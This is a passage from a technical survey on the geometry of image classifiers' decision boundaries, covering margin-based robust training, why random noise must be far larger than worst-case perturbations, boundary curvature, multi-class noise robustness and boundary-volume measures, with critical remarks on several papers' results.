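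Other methods use distances in input space. Elsayed and colleagues estimate each distance by dividing the score gap by the length of its gradient, and penalise every example whose estimate is below a chosen threshold. The later methods MMA and DyART search for nearby boundary points instead.

Moving the boundary away from one example can bring it closer to another, so DyART gives priority to the examples with the smallest margins. If a correctly classified example's distance R from the boundary is below a threshold, it adds e^(−αR)/α to the loss, where α is a constant. Examples beyond the threshold add nothing.

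*Does simple trump complex?* takes a simplified version of Elsayed and colleagues' method and adds parts of DyART to see which parts help. All the networks are 16-layer CNNs for CIFAR-10, and attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. APGD-CE, the cross-entropy version of APGD, is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| Training | Accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
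| Simple method | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With a period of ordinary training first | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With that period and the exponential penalty | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Simple method with a search for the boundary | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Complete DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The paper concludes that the initial period of ordinary training and the exponential penalty make networks more robust, but the last column contradicts this at the tested radius of 8/255. Within that radius, AutoAttack found a misclassified point for almost every image whose label APGD-CE had failed to change, so the higher scores in the middle column mostly reflect APGD-CE's failures. The two training changes may still have enlarged margins that remained below 8/255, but the tests don't measure that.

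A likely cause is that the simple method, to save computation, treats the length of the gradient as a constant when it updates the weights. Each update therefore enlarges the score gap as if that would increase the distance to the boundary. Larger scores alone don't move the boundary, but they can make an attack based on cross-entropy fail.

DyART instead computes how the distance itself changes with the weights. The paper suggests that this may explain DyART's success under AutoAttack. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this calculation, because DyART also uses the exponential penalty and the search for the boundary, and no other network in the table has all of these parts.

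### Why random noise has to be larger

Even if we know the smallest distance to the boundary for every image, we don't know how far away the boundary is in other directions. If an image is at distance D from a flat boundary and we move it in a random direction, at an angle θ to the shortest path, it has to travel D/|cos θ| to reach the boundary, going forwards or backwards.

In d dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between a direction and the d coordinate axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/d. We can choose the axes so that one runs along the shortest path. A typical value of |cos θ| is then about 1/√d, and the image has to travel about √d times as far as in the worst direction. This factor varies a lot between directions. When d is large, √d cos θ is approximately a standard normal variable, so the middle 90% of directions require distances between 0.5√d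 D and 16√d D.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate has a total length of about σ√d, but its component perpendicular to the boundary has standard deviation σ. The chance of crossing is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D/σ. If a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, a worst-case perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by only 0.07 brightness levels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels changes the label only about 16% of the time.

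*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) also studies attacks restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Projecting the weight difference onto the subspace multiplies its length by about √(m/d), so the smallest effective perturbation grows from D to about √(d/m) D. An attacker limited to one-hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which may still be too small to notice on a large image.

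They prove a similar result for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by κ = 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at its most sharply bent point. For large m, the theorem requires κD to be at most about 0.2m/d. This condition applies to each pairwise boundary separately, so it doesn't restrict the sharp corners where two of them meet.

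Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi extend the analysis to other norms in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018). If the noise is uniform within a limit on each coordinate, as in the ℓ∞ norm, the factor √d becomes ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂, where a is the weight difference. This ratio is about 0.8√d when a points in a random direction. It is 1 if the classifier uses a single coordinate, and random noise is then nearly as harmful as an attack, regardless of the input's dimension.

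### Whether trained networks have flat boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues inferred from noise measurements that the decision boundaries of four networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have little curvature. They tested the networks with subspaces that had between a hundredth and a quarter as many dimensions as the input. The average perturbation was within 10% of the prediction for a flat boundary in all four networks, and within 4% in the two ImageNet networks.

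κ is difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so they instead drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary, each through the worst-case direction and a random one. The boundary looked nearly flat in these sections except at corners, and its curvature there was small enough for the theorem to apply with m = d/1,000. The condition is far stricter for fully random noise, which corresponds to m = 1.

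Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise on VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet network. They assumed only that the boundary near the image lies between two parallel planes, so their result also covers the bent boundaries of ReLU networks. For every norm they tried, their formula, with a constant fitted to a linear classifier for MNIST, predicted the noise level at which 1.5% of noisy copies changed label. It also predicted that coarse rounding of pixel values would do little harm, and most images kept their label with only three bits per value.

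Franceschi and colleagues' predictions were less accurate when they added noise only to nearly white pixels. Images with many such pixels tolerated more noise than the theory allows. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise does not point in random directions relative to the boundary. They also estimated distances to the boundary with DeepFool, which tends to overestimate them, so the true ratio between random and worst-case perturbations may be higher than they measured.

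Agreement with the √d rule is weaker evidence for flatness than it seems, because random noise is much more sensitive to some kinds of curvature than to others. A boundary that bends towards the image with curvature κ is about κt²/2 closer than a flat one at a sideways distance t from the point nearest the image.

- If the boundary bends in every direction, noise of length √d D brings it closer by κdD²/2. This equals the whole distance D when κD = 2/d, or about 0.000013 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Even slight curvature of this kind would break the rule.
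- If it bends in only one direction, the noise moves the image by only about D in that direction. The boundary comes closer by κD²/2, which is small unless κD is close to 2.

The measurements are therefore evidence against a boundary that bends towards the image in most directions, but they provide little evidence about strong curvature in a few. A 2017 review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard describes boundaries that curve strongly in a few directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise reports that the boundary ranges from highly curved to mostly flat in two-dimensional sections, depending on the directions chosen, and that it is far from the image in most random sections.

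The few curved directions matter to an attacker. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) studies single perturbations that change the labels of most images. In a flat model of the boundary, such a perturbation can exist because the perpendiculars to the boundary near different images lie roughly in a common subspace. But this subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model gives only a large upper bound on the perturbation's size. The paper concludes that flat boundaries cannot fully explain networks' vulnerability, and that curvature contains crucial information about it.

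### Several boundaries at once

With more than two classes, noise can push an image across any of several boundaries. The chance of a label change then depends on the distance to each boundary and on the angles between them. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, give an exact formula for linear classifiers. For a point x with predicted class u, let D_v be its distance to the pairwise boundary with rival v. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probability that the label stays the same is

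P(Z_v < D_v/σ for every rival v),

where the Z_v are standard normal variables. The correlation between Z_v and Z_k is the cosine of the angle between w_u − w_v and w_u − w_k.

This follows because noise e changes the gap to rival v by (w_u − w_v)·e. Dividing this change by ‖w_u − w_v‖ gives a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the label changes if this variable falls below −D_v for any rival. Adding the separate crossing probabilities would double-count noise that crosses two boundaries, and the correlations between the variables correct for this.

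In the three-class example with w₁ = (3, 0), w₂ = (2, 0) and w₃ = (−1, 3), all four points below are at distance 1 from the nearest boundary. The last column gives the chance that noise with σ = 1 changes the label.

| Point | Class | Distances to the boundaries | Correlation | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −10) | 1 | 1 and 6.8 | 0.80 | 15.9% |
| (−0.76, 0.66) | 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.99 | 17.2% |
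| (1, −0.33) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 22.0% |
| (−1, −2.41) | 2 | 1 and 1 | −0.71 | 31.7% |

The first point has only one boundary nearby. The region of class 3 is a wedge of 172 degrees, so its two boundaries almost form a single line, and noise that crosses one usually crosses the other. The region of class 2 is a wedge of 45 degrees, where noise in two quite different directions changes the label. The risk there is almost twice that of a single boundary. With L classes, the risk can be at most L − 1 times that of a single boundary.

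For deep networks, Han and colleagues replace each weight difference with the gradient of the score gap. A second version averages the gaps and gradients over a few noisy copies of the image, which makes it more accurate when the noise is stronger. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on an 18-layer network, the first version took 2 seconds on a graphics processor and the second took 6. Counting label changes among 10,000 noisy copies of each image took 20 minutes.

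In their networks the correlations were far from zero, so treating the boundaries as independent would be wrong. Softmax confidence was a poor estimate of the probability, partly because it doesn't depend on σ. There were also large differences between classes, with frogs far more robust to noise than airplanes on CIFAR-10.

The estimates were most accurate for weak noise and for networks with smoother scores, but the paper's theoretical error bound is doubtful. For quadratic boundaries, the bound multiplies the curvatures for all the rival classes. It is therefore zero if any boundary is flat, even if that boundary is far away and the nearby one is strongly curved.

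Real disturbances are seldom equally strong in all directions. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) propose modelling the likely errors separately for each input, for example from the known accuracy of a sensor, and then sampling them. Two inputs at the same distance from a single flat boundary can then differ in how likely an error is to change their label, because errors parallel to the boundary never change it. Curvature also matters, because a boundary that bends around an input leaves fewer safe directions than one that bends away.

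Scher and Trügler compared the two kinds of robustness on flower measurements and radar signals, both with two classes. The distance and the probability of a label change ranked the inputs partly differently, and their agreement depended on the assumed strength of the errors. Scher and Trügler say that boundary shape is not a problem for linear classifiers, which is true for two classes but, as the table shows, not for three.

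### The volume near the boundary

Another approach is to measure how much boundary there is in a region. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this from the share of random points that lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. The method relies on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a smooth boundary with surface area S, generalised to many dimensions, the volume within ε of it is

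2εS + terms in ε³, ε⁵ and higher odd powers.

The higher terms depend on curvature. For small ε they are negligible, and the volume is proportional to the surface area.

The surface area of the decision boundary near an image does not determine how likely random noise is to change the label. If a wrong class occupies many thin sheets near the image, the boundary around them has a large area, but adding random noise rarely moves the image into one.

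Burfitt and colleagues sample three kinds of region:

- the whole space of possible images
- small cubes around the training images
- small cubes around boundary points that they find on straight lines between training images of different classes

They draw 100,000 points and count those whose label FGSM can change with a step of size ε. They set ε between 0.0003 and 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, so the count tends to be too low.

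FGSM measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, while Weyl's formula uses the Euclidean norm. To relate the two, Burfitt and colleagues derive an average ratio of Euclidean to ℓ∞ distance that approaches 0.8 in high dimensions. But the ratio can't be below 1, because the Euclidean distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance. The derivation omits a factor of √d, where d is the input dimension. The correct ratio is about 0.8√d, or about 44 for CIFAR-10. The error doesn't affect comparisons between networks with the same input size, because the missing factor is the same for all of them.

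They used the measure to study dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each data set and type of network, they trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. In CNNs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the volume around the training images was usually smallest at or slightly below the rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally grew with the dropout rate.

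The results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the volume around the training images fell steadily as dropout increased, while accuracy peaked near a maximum of the volume between classes. The experiments show only that boundary volume and accuracy often have turning points at similar dropout rates, not that they are inversely proportional, as the paper's summary claims.

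On MNIST, the volume around the training images grew faster than linearly with ε. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to curvature, which became less noticeable with more dropout. Their samples describe the boundary some distance from the images. The cubes extend 0.2 from the image in each coordinate, so a random point in one is typically at a Euclidean distance of about 3.2 from an MNIST image. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues measured an average distance to the nearest boundary of 1.33 on their MNIST network, less than half as far.
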